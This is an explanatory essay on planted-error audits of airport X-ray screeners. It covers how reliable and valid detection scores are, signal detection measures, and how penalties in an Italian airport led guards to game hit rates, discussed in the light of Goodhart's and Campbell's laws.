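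Immediate feedback prevents a reviewer from taking a real error for a test, but she can misread the message that an error was not planted as an all-clear. Delayed feedback avoids that misreading but lets her take a real error for a test. Immediate feedback seems safer if an inspection of the bag, or a second reading of the plan, follows automatically whenever the error was not planted. A screen that displayed "not a test: inspect this bag" would also be harder to mistake for an all-clear.

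### Planting a broad and changing mix

The obvious way to counter this shift of attention is to plant many kinds of errors and keep changing them. This works fully in the two-error example. If the staff plant equal numbers of wrong quantities and wrong dates, the officer's score is the average of her two detection rates. She scores highest by spending 30 seconds on each kind of error, and that split also catches the most real errors.

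The mix of planted errors doesn't have to match the mix of real ones exactly. Suppose 70% of the planted errors are wrong quantities, although real errors are evenly divided. The officer would maximise her score by spending about 38 seconds on quantities, and she would catch 76% of real errors, only two points fewer than with the ideal division. Leaving out a kind of error is a far worse mistake than getting its share wrong. If some errors do more harm than others, the staff should plant more of the harmful kinds than their frequency alone would suggest.

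TIP libraries already follow this approach to some extent. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied had two libraries. The one used with machines that show a bag from two angles contained about 650 images of bombs, 150 of guns, 150 of knives and 52 of other items. Each object appeared in four images, from different angles, so the 52 images of other items showed only 13 objects. A screener could become very good at finding those 13 and remain poor at finding anything else in the category.

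A broader library also makes scores less precise. A screener who saw 345 planted threats in half a year, drawn evenly from this library, would see about 224 bombs and only 18 items from the "other" category. If she found 80% of each, the margin of error would be about five percentage points for the bombs and 18 for the other items. The airport could tell whether she was good at finding bombs, but would learn little about how well she found the other items. It could pool many screeners' results to learn which kinds of threat they miss as a group, though this wouldn't show who needs training.

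Adding more kinds of planted error also makes each kind rarer. With threats projected into 2.9% of bags, only about one bag in 660 would contain an item from the "other" category, so planting does less to counter the tendency to miss rare things. If the staff plant more errors to compensate, reviewers spend more time on fictitious mistakes. Someone has to invent and check every new kind. In the calculation about announcements, a reviewer who finds checking difficult gives up when the test is broad and unpredictable, so a broader mix can discourage the people who most need help.

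An organisation can check whether attention has narrowed by occasionally planting a new kind of error without announcing it. In the example, an officer who had moved to 50/10 would find 92% of the familiar kind but only 39% of the new one, a difference large enough to show up in a few dozen plans. The new kind might just be harder to find, so the staff should also try it on reviewers who have never taken part in the audit. Each new kind works only until reviewers learn about it.

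No mix of planted errors can include kinds that nobody has thought of. A second reviewer could find some of these by rereading a random sample of ordinary plans, and the officer couldn't prepare for that check by concentrating on particular kinds of error. But at one real error per 1,000 plans, the second reviewer would have to reread about 1,000 plans to find one, and the officer might already have caught it.

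## What a rising detection score shows

Suppose the officer catches 80% of planted errors in the programme's first year, 86% in the second and 92% in the third. She may also be catching more real errors, but any of the adaptations described so far could have raised her score. So could changes unrelated to how she reads, such as easier planted errors.

Buser and colleagues analysed a similar rise on a much larger scale. Between July 2015 and June 2019, 728 screeners at a European airport responded to 1,199,838 projected threats in cabin baggage. Their average hit rate rose over the four years, reaching 90% after two and a half years. Over the same period, the scores became less useful for telling stronger screeners from weaker ones.

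### How to measure reliability

Under TIP, luck affects every score, because the software picks the threat, the bag and the position at random. One screener may get a gun in a half-empty bag while another gets a bomb behind a laptop. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects lasting differences between them and not this kind of chance:

reliability = variance of true hit rates / (variance of true hit rates + variance due to chance)

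A screener's true hit rate is the one she would reach over an endless series of planted threats. Nobody can observe it, so Buser and colleagues estimated reliability by splitting each screener's record in half. They sorted the events by time, paired neighbouring ones and randomly assigned one event from each pair to each half. They then correlated the two hit rates across screeners, repeated the random split 10,000 times and averaged the results. If the scores were pure luck, the correlation would be about zero.

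More events make a score more reliable because easy and hard images increasingly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula, which two psychologists published separately in 1910, gives the size of the gain. If a test has reliability r₁ and someone makes it k times as long, its new reliability is

r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Solving for k shows how much longer the test has to be to reach a chosen reliability:

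k = [r₂ × (1 − r₁)] / [r₁ × (1 − r₂)]

In the first half-year at the airport, 93 events per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. Reaching 0.8 would take (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.2), or about 1.71, times as many events, which is about 159 per screener.

The formula assumes that all items measure the same ability and that luck on one item is independent of luck on another. TIP may violate these assumptions, since the library changes and screeners may improve within six months. Buser and colleagues therefore compared the formula's predictions with reliabilities calculated directly from 5 to 50 events, and the two agreed well.

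### Why reliability fell as scores rose

| Half-year | Events needed for 0.7 | Events needed for 0.8 | Events needed for 0.9 | Screeners with too few events for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2015 | 93 | 159 | 357 | 25% |
| July to December 2017 | 112 | 191 | 429 | 21% |
| January to June 2019 | 189 | 324 | 728 | 82% |

Buser and colleagues cite textbook advice that a reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. A score that has consequences for the person should have a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.9 required 728 planted threats, and no screener saw that many in the last half-year.

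This was partly because screeners saw fewer threats. The study's totals imply an average of about 340 threats per screener in the first half-year and just under 200 in the last, when more screeners worked part of the time in other areas or on systems outside the study. The number of events needed doubled because the scores bunched near the top, not because screeners saw fewer threats.

Suppose screeners' true hit rates average 80%, with a standard deviation of six percentage points. If each screener is scored on 100 events, chance adds a standard deviation of four points, so the reliability is 36 / (36 + 16), or 0.69. Later, the average rises to 92% and the standard deviation of the true rates falls to three points. Chance now adds only 2.7 points, because a rate near 100% has less room to vary, but the reliability falls to 9 / (9 + 7.4), or 0.55. The scores are now closer to the true rates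 on average, but they are worse at ranking screeners. At the airport, chance variation also shrank, but the true differences shrank faster.

The fall in reliability doesn't mean that security got worse. If every screener found 95% of bombs, their scores would have almost no reliability even though security would be good. Low reliability matters if the airport wants to use the scores to decide who needs training, because it can no longer tell the good screeners from the very good ones. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

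Hofer and Schwaninger ran into the same ceiling effect in 2005. Even with seven months of data, the hit rates of 333 cabin baggage screeners on even and odd days correlated at only 0.33. Correlations between successive blocks of months reached at most 0.58. Among 74 screeners of hold baggage, the even-odd correlation was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after sixteen. The hold library was harder, and each bomb always appeared in the same place in the same stored bag, which reduced the role of luck. The cabin screeners had also practised for several weeks on the same library the researchers then used to measure them, while the hold screeners had practised on other images. This familiarity may have helped push the cabin scores to the ceiling before the study began.

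High reliability would not have shown what the scores measured, either. A screener who recognises projected bombs by their tint will score well in both halves of the record, and so will one who habitually stops a fifth of all bags. Both differ consistently from their colleagues, and the formula counts consistent differences as true variance.

### How much luck can move one person's score

Suppose an airport sets a pass mark of 80% and a screener's true hit rate is 85%. She would score below the mark about 17% of the time on 20 events, about 7% of the time on 100 events, and less than 1% of the time on 345 events. If the airport judged her every month on 20 new events, she would have an 89% chance of failing at least once in a year. American airports review TIP scores monthly, according to GAO, although the number of events per screener may be larger than 20.

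Luck also helps weak screeners. Someone with a true hit rate of 75% reaches the mark about 41% of the time when tested on 20 events and 15% when tested on 100.

Comparing two years is even harder, because luck affects both scores. If the officer's staff plant 50 errors a year, a rise from 80% to 92% means she caught 46 instead of 40. The margin of error on that 12-point rise is about 13 points, so her commander can't rule out luck. But luck can't explain the airport's rise, because it is based on about 100,000 to 190,000 events in each half-year.

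### Whether higher scores go with better results in covert tests

A reliable score may still measure the wrong thing. To check how well TIP scores reflect screeners' ability to catch real threats, Buser and colleagues compared them with the results of covert tests at the same airport. They used only tests with an item in a bag, and matched each one with the same screener's TIP hit rate over the half-year before and after it.

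The sample sizes vary slightly within the paper. One passage gives 1,194 tests of 474 screeners, the abstract gives 1,184 tests of 474, and the description of the analysis gives 1,184 tests of 468. Only the last pair fits the reported average of 2.53 tests per screener. The counts by type of item add up to 1,483, which matches neither total of tests.

Screeners with higher TIP hit rates were more likely to find the auditor's item. For each standard deviation in TIP hit rate, the odds of finding it rose by a factor of 1.46, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.25 to 1.72. These figures are based on the coefficient in the table of results; the text gives 1.48. Screeners found 79% of the items on average. Starting from that average, a screener one standard deviation above the mean TIP hit rate would find about 85% of the items, and a screener one standard deviation below it would find about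 72%.

This is good evidence that high TIP scores don't come only from tricks that work on projected images, because an auditor's gun has no projection flaws and no library contains an image of that particular bag. But a lower criterion could produce the same association, because screeners who stop more bags will find more projected bombs and more of the auditors' guns. The researchers couldn't check this because they had no usable false alarm rates.

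The score also overstates the detection rate for real threats. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener with 90% on TIP will probably find fewer than 90% of real threats, since the hit rate in covert tests was lower. The size of the gap depends on how hard the auditors make the tests. In the study's model, an average screener at one checkpoint finds a gun in about 82% of the simplest tests and about 35% of the most complex ones. This difference may be exaggerated, since the team that gave the final difficulty ratings knew the results and may have rated an item harder because someone had missed it.

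In *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment*, Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe (2018) gave TSA officers 72 simulated bag images on a tablet and found that those who did well were also faster and more accurate at the checkpoint. Buser and colleagues report that Mitroff and colleagues also compared TIP scores with covert tests and found a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another.

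These correlations could be weak because each person received only a few covert tests. The expected correlation between two measures is at most the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If TIP scores have a reliability of 0.7 and a handful of covert tests per person has a reliability of 0.2, that maximum is √0.14, or about 0.37, even if both measure the same skill. A correlation of 0.31 would then be close to the maximum. A correlation of zero is harder to explain this way, unless the second sample was small.

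### Why a valid ranking doesn't validate the rise

Buser and colleagues conclude that TIP can distinguish better screeners from worse ones and can be used to compare performance over time, but their evidence for the first claim is considerably stronger. A spelling test can rank pupils correctly every year even if the teacher reuses the same words and the average mark rises because pupils remember the list. Likewise, TIP scores could identify the better screeners in both 2015 and 2019, although the rise between those years came from screeners' familiarity with the images.

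The covert tests from the same four years could help answer this question, but the published model has no term for the date, and the paper gives only one average for the whole period. It therefore doesn't show whether screeners found more of the auditors' items in 2019 than in 2015. Buser and colleagues say they could not separate better detection from familiarity with the images.

Their list of possible causes also includes personnel selection, which can raise an average without anyone learning anything. Suppose ten of 100 screeners find 60% of planted threats and the other 90 find 88%. The average is 85.2%. If the ten weakest leave and people as good as the rest replace them, the average rises to 88% and the scores move closer together, as they did at the airport. There were 403 screeners in the first half-year, 497 in the last, and 728 over the whole period, so many must have joined or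 left. If the scores are valid, a rise caused by selection would still benefit passengers, but an airport would be wrong to credit its training for it. The airport could check by following only the screeners who stayed throughout.

Changes to the image library can also affect the score. GAO reported in 2016 that the TSA used results from airports to adjust its images. It might replace an image that nearly everyone found with a harder one, and reassess one that screeners often missed to check whether it was unrealistically difficult. Screeners could therefore improve while the score stayed flat because the images had become harder, or the score could rise only because the TSA had removed images they often missed.

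A national average can also rise because airports with low scores are missing from the figures. Nearly 14% of American airports submitted no TIP results in fiscal year 2013, partly because new X-ray machines could not run the software at first. GAO asked the TSA to look for national trends, and the TSA examined several months of results. According to GAO's follow-up, the TSA said in July 2017 that TIP was effective for keeping screeners vigilant but of little use for designing training, because the threats appear at random. It preferred to rely on intelligence, covert tests and separate sessions in reading images.

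### What false alarms add

Hit rates alone can also hide an improvement. *Determining the efficacy of visual inspections at detecting non-biosecurity–compliant goods* describes an experiment in which biosecurity inspectors picked out marked models from unmarked ones over five rounds. They missed 37.9% of the marked models in the first round and 39.5% in the last, but their false alarm rate fell from 6.1% to about 3%. These figures give a d′ of 1.85 in the first round and 2.14 in the last, so the inspectors had become better at telling the models apart.

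The experiment also counted lucky guesses, in which an inspector picked a marked model but pointed to the wrong feature. These fell from 4.6% of marked models to 1.5%. The officer's staff could make the same distinction. If the officer sends back a plan with a planted fuel error because she dislikes its date, she has not found the error. A reviewer who rejects a fifth of all sound plans will also reject some faulty ones by accident. Counting a hit only when the reviewer gives the right reason removes most of these from the score.

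In Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin study, individual screeners stopped between 0% and 19% of the bags that had no projected threat. Two screeners with equal hit rates could therefore differ greatly in sensitivity. Some of these stops may have been correct, but real threats are so rare that they can hardly explain such a wide range.

Even with a good false alarm rate, d′ may mislead. It assumes that impressions vary equally among faulty and sound items. Buser's dissertation discusses several studies of X-ray images in which bags with a threat varied more, so that the spread for harmless bags was only about 0.6 times as large. She recommends another measure of sensitivity, dₐ, which allows for this. With s for the ratio of the two spreads,

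dₐ = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

The value chosen for s can change the conclusion. When the officer went from 80% hits and 10% false alarms to 90% and 20%, her d′ stayed at 2.12, which suggested that she had only lowered her criterion. If s is 0.6, however, her dₐ rises from 1.95 to 2.17. A lower criterion alone would have brought her hit rate to about 87% at 20% false alarms, so the other three percentage points would reflect better judgement. Nobody knows the right value of s for supply plans. Her staff could estimate it by asking her to rate how suspicious each plan looks instead of only approving or rejecting it.

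### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations for a rising score predict different results on other measures. In the table, "new" planted errors are ones that reviewers have not seen and that were made by a different method.

| Why the score rose | Hit rate, familiar planted errors | Hit rate, new planted errors | False alarm rate | Hit rate, covert tests | Hit rate, real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
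| Better sensitivity | Up | Up | Unchanged or down | Up | Up |
| Lower criterion | Up | Up | Up | Up | Up |
| Signature | Up | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged, or down if reviewers search less without it |
| Test cue | Up | Up if the cue is present | May change during tests only | Up if reviewers notice the test | Up during tests only |
| Narrowed attention | Up | Up for the usual kinds, down for others | More about the usual kinds, fewer about others | Up for the usual kinds, down for others | Up for the usual kinds, down for others |

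A detection score can rise because reviewers have become better at telling errors from correct work or because they flag things more readily, and only the false alarm rate shows which. To find out whether reviewers are responding to cues that a test is under way, an organisation has to compare their detection rates at different times. To find out whether their attention has narrowed, it has to compare their detection rates for different kinds of error. If reviewers get better at finding the planted kinds and no worse at finding the rest, they have probably gained a specific skill without neglecting other errors.

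A detection score can rise for several reasons at once. Reviewers who learn a signature may also become more careful. If scores rose by ten points on familiar errors and four on new ones, that would suggest that less than half the gain extends to errors without the signature, assuming the new errors are as hard to find as the familiar ones were at first.

The airport's published figures fill in only the first column. Hit rates rose, but the study doesn't separate new images from old ones, give false alarm rates or report covert tests by year. TIP offers few test cues, and screeners' success in covert tests makes it unlikely that signatures explain most of the differences between screeners. The rise could still have come from better sensitivity, a lower criterion, familiar images or a mix of these.

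The airport could find out more with little extra work, because it already replaces some of its images every year. It could prepare 400 new images, randomly assign 100 to enter the library in each of four years, and compare how often screeners found each batch in its first few weeks. If they found 80% of the first batch and 88% of the last, familiarity with particular images could not explain the gain, because both batches were new to them. They might still have learned a feature that all projected images share. Each batch would also draw thousands of responses but contain only 100 images, so most of the uncertainty in its hit rate would come from how difficult those images happened to be. If hit rates for individual images had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, each batch's average would have a margin of error of about three points.

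Covert tests would help with the shared feature as long as screeners didn't notice them, which American airports had trouble ensuring. The European airport ran about 300 usable tests a year, enough for a good chance of finding a rise in the detection rate from 75% to 85% between two years. Finding a rise to 80% would require about 1,100 tests in each year. Since the airport recorded the date and difficulty of every test, it could look for a ten-point rise in its existing records.

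## What happens when scores carry rewards and penalties

In most of the examples so far, the officer gained little from a high score except her commander's good opinion. Suppose he announces that reviewers who catch fewer than 80% of the planted errors in a month will lose a weekend's leave, and the top three will get an extra day off. She may well read more carefully, but she also has a stronger reason to raise her score in whatever way takes the least effort. A better score therefore becomes weaker evidence of better reviewing.

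### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known name for this problem, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary policy. According to *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018), Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, and a co-author found signs in 1970 of a fairly stable relationship between the money supply and later changes in output and prices. Such relationships broke down when policymakers tried to use them to steer the economy. At a 1975 conference in Sydney, Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

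In a recollection reprinted as *Goodhart's Law* (2018), Charles Goodhart calls his law a throwaway line that he meant to be funny, but he was making a serious observation. The oil shock and other upheavals of 1973 and 1974 would have disturbed many economic relationships anyway, yet the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the measures that policymakers had chosen as targets.

Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the law concerns genuine regularities that hold only under the institutions in place when the data were collected. Buser and colleagues found that screeners with higher TIP scores also did better in covert tests. Their result applies to the consequences that screeners at that airport faced between 2015 and 2019, and the relationship could weaken if the airport began to cut pay for low scores.

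In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated a law similar to Goodhart's. He argued that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid private contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to questions from the final test. The scores stopped measuring what the pupils knew, as Goodhart's law predicts, and the teaching got worse.

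Both kinds of damage can occur in a planted-error audit. If the officer protects her leave by sending back every other plan, her score no longer measures how well she judges plans, and units get their water late.

### Honest effort, gaming and cheating

An officer who checks every fuel figure because her staff plant fuel errors is making an honest effort, even if she neglects the dates. She is responding to the audit's incentives, and the staff can redirect her attention by planting a better mix of errors.

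Gaming means raising the score within the rules without improving the work. If a reviewer gets credit for returning a plan that contains a planted error and no penalty for returning one that doesn't, she can raise her score by returning plans she has hardly read. The staff can discourage this by changing how they calculate the score.

Cheating breaks a rule or deceives the people who rely on the result. The San Francisco managers cheated by having covert testers followed and warning the screeners. Campbell described police departments that, under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes, left complaints out of their records or added them only after solving the crime. A better formula can't correct false records, so somebody independent has to check them.

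Gaming is not always easy to identify. The Texarkana contractors argued that everyone had agreed to define success as higher scores on that particular test, though most people found their conduct scandalous. One way to judge is to ask whether the reviewer would do the same if nobody kept score. An officer who returns more plans because she now believes that errors are common would still do so, while one who returns them only to save her leave would stop. Both return more plans while the audit is running, so their commander can't tell from the number of returned plans who is gaming it.

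### What follows a low score

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that, under EU rules, many airports send screeners to remedial training if their TIP hit rate falls below a minimum. These screeners must pass a test in interpreting X-ray images before they can screen again. The hit rate is the only TIP score that triggers the training.

American rules are similar. GAO's 2016 audit lists remedial training as the consequence of missing a monthly TIP target, which the government keeps secret. A screener who fails a covert test must immediately stop doing that part of the job until they complete remedial training. Screeners must also pass an annual proficiency review to keep their jobs. The review combines computer image tests with practical demonstrations, all done away from the working checkpoint. None of these consequences is a bonus or a pay cut.

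The TSA once interpreted covert test results more cautiously. In 2003, GAO reported in *Airport Passenger Screening* that the agency considered them a "snapshot" of someone's ability to detect threats at one moment, not a measure of performance.

Both systems use a low TIP score mainly to identify people who need more attention. This protects screeners from bad luck, since someone who had a difficult month usually loses only some hours to training. It protects less well against gaming, because a European screener who presses the button often enough to stay above the minimum never triggers the additional test.

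The Italian airport Bassetti studied took TIP results into account in the test guards had to pass every three years to stay qualified. For a few months, the guards' employer also tied money to their monthly TIP scores.

### Penalties at an Italian airport

*Airport security contradictions* (Bassetti, 2017) describes 13 months of observation at a medium-sized airport in northern Italy, beginning in April 2013. Bassetti later interviewed 24 guards and 14 police officers. A private security company employed the more than 100 guards who worked at the checkpoint, but the police supervised them.

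Guards had 15 seconds to press the button after a projected image appeared. If they pressed it when there was no projected image, they got a yellow message, and they called the result a "non-TIP". These false alarms didn't affect the score, but at first colleagues and superiors took a high rate of them as a sign of insecurity and inexperience.

The guards already studied the images together. Whenever a new one appeared, the guard at the screen showed it to any colleagues who were free. One guard caught a projected image of three round objects and wondered what they were. A colleague recognised "the three balls", which had once fooled him. Both could now spot the image, but neither knew whether the objects were bombs, and they didn't pursue the question.

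On some monitors, guards could also recognise a projected threat by a slight difference in brightness at its edges. A guard who noticed one on a colleague's screen might quickly point it out, so individual scores depended partly on who was nearby.

The company responsible for the X-ray equipment replaced the library of 6,000 images every six months. Until September 2013, most images showed dangerous objects such as guns and bomb parts. The library introduced that month added many items that were merely prohibited, such as nail files and large bottles of liquid, and even small bottles that passengers could carry but had to put through the machine separately. Such items are common in ordinary bags, and one guard worried that she would forget to look for a knife while wondering whether a packet of sweets was a projection.

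The security company independently began to punish low scores. Guards who detected less than 80% in a month received a formal letter and had to work unpaid extra hours, give up part of their wages, or both. The three guards with the highest scores received a €50 fuel voucher.

The guards objected to both the images and how their scores were calculated. Some kept their own records of hits and misses, or photographed images they considered unfair. One guard missed a Swiss card, a flat set of small tools, which he and a colleague believed was not prohibited. He photographed the screen so he could dispute the letter he expected. Others complained that the monthly percentage did not account for how long each person had spent at the screen. This was reasonable, since a guard who had screened few bags would have seen few projected images, and luck would have affected the score more.

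The reviewers also began to show each other their letters. They rejected the images and the calculation, so a low score no longer embarrassed them. The company had unintentionally weakened this social pressure when it added a financial penalty.

Most importantly, the guards responded by pressing the button for nearly every container on the belt, except trays with shoes or a laptop. Each press stopped the belt, so queues grew. Bassetti calls this "pushing to be s(ec)ure", a name that covers both of the guards' reasons. They wanted to be sure of avoiding penalties, and they believed they would have more attention left for real threats if they stopped puzzling over which bottles were projections.

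The guards' middle manager mostly tolerated the practice and occasionally told them they were right. He answered for their performance to his superiors, the airport and the aviation authorities, so he presumably had his own reasons to welcome higher hit rates. A high rate of non-TIPs, once a sign of inexperience, became acceptable.

The guards also faced an evaluation that discouraged careful checking. In October 2013, inspectors from the national aviation authority had some of them screen four complex bags in less than 30 seconds and told them to stop the belt only for a bomb. One guard stopped it to look more closely at a tangle of cables that might have been a bomb. The examiner told her that she shouldn't have, even though she could lose wages for missing a projected nail file.

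Guards held meetings, some through their union, and took the matter to the labour inspectorate. The company eventually withdrew the penalties. After that, its letters only told guards that they had scored below 80% and needed two extra hours of simulator training. But the guards kept pressing the button. In November 2014, one told Bassetti that he still pressed it for every liquid because "I don't know whether it's the real or the fictitious one".

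### Separating the penalties from the new images

Both changes came in the same season, so nobody can say how much the penalties alone contributed. The guards kept pressing after the penalties ended, which suggests that the new images were enough to sustain the habit. But low scores still brought letters and counted towards requalification, and people may continue a habit their manager has approved even after the original reason has gone.

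The new image library and the penalties probably reinforced each other, as Bassetti argues. Disputed images made the penalties seem less legitimate, and the penalties gave guards a reason to care about every disputed image. An employer could separate the effects by introducing the penalties six months after a new library, or at only some checkpoints. The Italian company had no such plan. The ethnography does not give hit rates from before and after the change, so it shows how guards adapted but not whether they found more or fewer real weapons.

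It is also debatable whether the guards were gaming the system. If staff plant bottles and count each missed bottle as an error, a guard who reports every bottle is following the instructions rather literally. Similarly, if the officer's staff removed commas as planted errors, she would return every plan that was missing one, and the penalty would only make her more consistent. In both cases, the first thing to fix is the choice of planted errors.

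### How pressing at random raises a hit rate

Suppose a screener finds 85% of planted threats and stops 10% of harmless bags. She then starts to press the button for a random 60% of the images that she would otherwise have passed. With H for her old hit rate, F for her old false alarm rate and g for the share of passed images on which she presses, her new rates are

new hit rate = H + (1 − H) × g

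new false alarm rate = F + (1 − F) × g

She used to miss 15% of the planted threats. She now catches 60% of those by accident, so her hit rate rises from 85% to 94%, but her false alarm rate also rises from 10% to 64%.

Pressing at random is the crudest way for a reviewer to raise her hit rate. She could also lower her criterion by pressing whenever an image looks slightly suspicious, which would produce the same hit rate with far fewer false alarms.

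| | Hit rate, planted threats | False alarm rate | d′ | Hit rate minus false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screening | 85% | 10% | 2.32 | 75 points |
| Random presses on 60% of passed images | 94% | 64% | 1.20 | 30 points |
| Pressing on weaker evidence | 94% | 22% | 2.32 | 72 points |

An airport that records only hits would give a screener the same score for either method, and might praise her for it. If 1,000 bags include 29 planted threats, pressing at random gives her fewer than three additional hits and more than 500 additional false alarms.

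The weakest screeners gain the most. To reach a pass mark T, a screener needs to press on a share

g = (T − H) / (1 − H)

of the images she would otherwise pass. With a pass mark of 80%, someone who finds 60% of threats can reach it on average by pressing for half of those images. Improving her search by 20 points would probably take her months, if she could do it at all. A penalty based only on hits therefore gives the people whom an airport most needs to identify the strongest reason to hide among the others.

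Random pressing could still catch real threats if staff searched every bag after a press, because searching a random 60% of bags by hand would find many weapons, though it would be extremely slow. If the screener instead sends the bag on after reading that nothing was projected, she has used the button only to check whether the image was planted. This raises her score just as much without making passengers any safer.

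### Charging for false alarms

A small penalty for false alarms would remove the incentive to press at random. Only about one in 200 of the images that this screener would normally pass contains a planted threat, so if a hit earns one point, a random press on one of those images earns 1/200 of a point on average. Any penalty larger than that makes random pressing lose points on average. If the penalty is still small, a screener with good reason to suspect a bag gains by pressing.

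A large penalty for false alarms would be dangerous. Suppose a hit adds one point and a false alarm subtracts one. To maximize her score, a screener should flag a bag only when it more likely than not contains a planted threat. With planted threats in 2.9% of bags and a d′ of 2.32, the formulas for the best criterion give a hit rate of 36%. She would almost never stop a harmless bag, but she would let most bombs through. The penalty should reflect the harm of a needless search relative to that of a missed threat, which an airport can estimate only roughly.

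Scoring screeners by d′ avoids having to choose a penalty for false alarms. Flagging bags at random lowers d′, and flagging them on weaker evidence leaves it unchanged, at least if the bell curves for bags with and without bombs have equal spreads. But scoring by d′ gives a screener no reason to set a sensible criterion for stopping a bag. Someone who lets most bombs through because she dislikes stopping the belt can have the same d′ as a colleague who stops a fifth of all bags.

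Most cabin systems can't calculate either score properly, because they may log a justified stop for a forbidden bottle in the same way as a needless one. Even so, a system that logs every stop on a bag without a projected threat can reveal extreme behaviour. No screener in Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin study stopped more than 19% of these bags, so someone who stopped 64% would stand out. The Italian system displayed a yellow message after every such stop, but better software would not have helped much, because the guards' manager knew what they were doing and had decided to accept it.

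Another remedy is to make screeners mark where the threat is, as Riz à Porta and colleagues did in their simulated task. If a random mark has a one-in-ten chance of landing on the threat, a screener who randomly marked 60% of the images they would otherwise pass would raise their hit rate from 85% to only about 86%.

### Managers whose results depend on the test

Managers may prefer an easy test even if nobody pays them for good results, especially when queues are long. Each failed covert test takes a screener off a duty until training is complete. In GAO's 2016 audit, officials at eight of the ten airports it contacted said it was sometimes hard to staff the checkpoints and also complete the training that the TSA already required.

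The TSA also reported the detection rates from its local covert tests every quarter to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and performance. Screeners did better on these tests than on those run by teams from headquarters. The TSA acknowledged that it needed more reliable figures, and in October 2018 it told the budget office that it was reassessing them.

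Starting in fiscal year 2018, the annual evaluations of airport security directors and their regional superiors included a criterion for covert tests. According to GAO, the detection rates from local and headquarters tests had to be within a set number of percentage points of each other, but they did not have to be high. This gave directors a reason not to make the local tests too easy, because doing so would widen the gap and hurt their own evaluations.

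But Goodhart's law also applies to a gap. A director could narrow it by keeping local tests secret, which is what the TSA wanted, or by letting screeners find out about the headquarters tests too. If both sets of tests leaked equally, the gap could disappear while both detection rates were inflated. There is no public evidence that a director did this before the TSA dropped the comparison in December 2018.

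It would be safer if the people who choose and run the test did not depend on its results. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the answers. But independence is not enough, because whoever chooses the planted errors also needs to know what reviewers should be looking for. The Italian guards' employer did not control the image library and couldn't have made it easier, but the contractor that did control it filled it with nail files and small bottles.

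### The case for consequences

Some consequences for low scores are hard to avoid. If ten of 100 screeners find 60% of threats and the other 90 find 88%, the ten weakest account for about 27% of all misses. An airport that knows who they are and keeps them at the screen is accepting those misses to avoid ten difficult conversations. Taking a screener off X-ray duty until she has improved protects passengers, so it can be justified even if she has tried her best, and it need not involve blame or lost wages.

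The case for penalties as a deterrent assumes that people miss threats partly because they don't try hard enough, and that they would try harder to avoid a loss. This is plausible for some reviewers, but the evidence is mixed. Belot and Schröder report that in their coin experiment, the strong penalty reduced mistakes but the weak one did not, and both made people return the coins late.

A pass mark also motivates only some people. Suppose a screener sees 60 planted threats a month and must find 80% of them. If her true hit rate is 80%, raising it by five points increases her chance of passing from about 58% to 89%, so she has good reason to try. A colleague at 92% will almost certainly pass anyway, and one at 60% will almost certainly fail even if she improves to 65%, unless she starts pressing the button at random. The €50 vouchers in Italy were similarly limited because only three of more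 than 100 guards could win one.

Penalties also work only if a miss is caused by lack of effort, which is difficult to establish. After each failed covert test, TSA testers had to attribute the failure to the screener's lack of knowledge, lack of skill, or failure to give a procedure enough importance. Penalties might help with the last cause, but the other two call for training. Headquarters testers told GAO that they chose one particular cause by default once they had ruled out the others. A separate government evaluation in 2017 found that testers were unsure what the three categories meant.

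For these reasons, the case for removing people who can't do the job is much stronger than the case for fining everyone below a pass mark. An employer can also reasonably punish a manager who cheats by tipping off screeners, because this is deliberate and proving it doesn't depend on a noisy score.

### Alternatives to fines and bonuses

Retraining is the most common alternative, and it does little harm when assigned by mistake. A good screener who falls below the required score through bad luck loses a few hours and may learn something. But training has to address the reason for the low score. Two more hours on a simulator might help a screener who doesn't recognise detonators, but they won't settle a disagreement about whether a small bottle should count as a threat.

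An organisation can also use the results to improve how the work is done. After the inspector general's covert tests in 2015 exposed weaknesses in US airport screening, the TSA gave its whole workforce an eight-hour course, which about 98% had completed by the end of that fiscal year. It also analysed covert-test results and tried a new procedure in which passengers take electronics larger than a mobile phone out of their bags. According to GAO, TSA documents describe better detection in the trial. If a laptop hides a bomb in an X-ray image, taking the laptop out of the bag is likely to help more than fining the screener.

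Campbell went further and recommended that researchers evaluate only policies and programmes, never individual people. He thought this was morally right, but he admitted that he also had a practical motive, because people whose careers are at stake can sabotage an evaluation. An airport can't follow this advice completely because it needs to know which screeners can't find bombs. It could still use individual results for training and report only group results to senior managers.

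Scoring teams instead of individuals would suit a workplace like the Italian checkpoint, where guards worked in small groups and already helped each other. Pointing out a threat on a colleague's screen would then count as good teamwork instead of distorting a personal score. In a team of 100, however, a guard who improves by ten points raises the team's score by only a tenth of a point, so she has little reason to try. In a team of four, she has more influence, but her colleagues may also press her to join them in reporting every bottle. A team score therefore needs a check on false alarms as much as an individual score does.

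Longer scoring periods reduce the influence of luck, and scoring over a fixed number of planted threats would be fairer than scoring over a fixed number of weeks. It would also have answered the Italian guards' complaint that the monthly percentage ignored time at the screen. But a weak screener may work for half a year before anyone is sure they are weak. An airport could give extra training after one month of low scores, and wait for several hundred planted threats before considering anything more serious.

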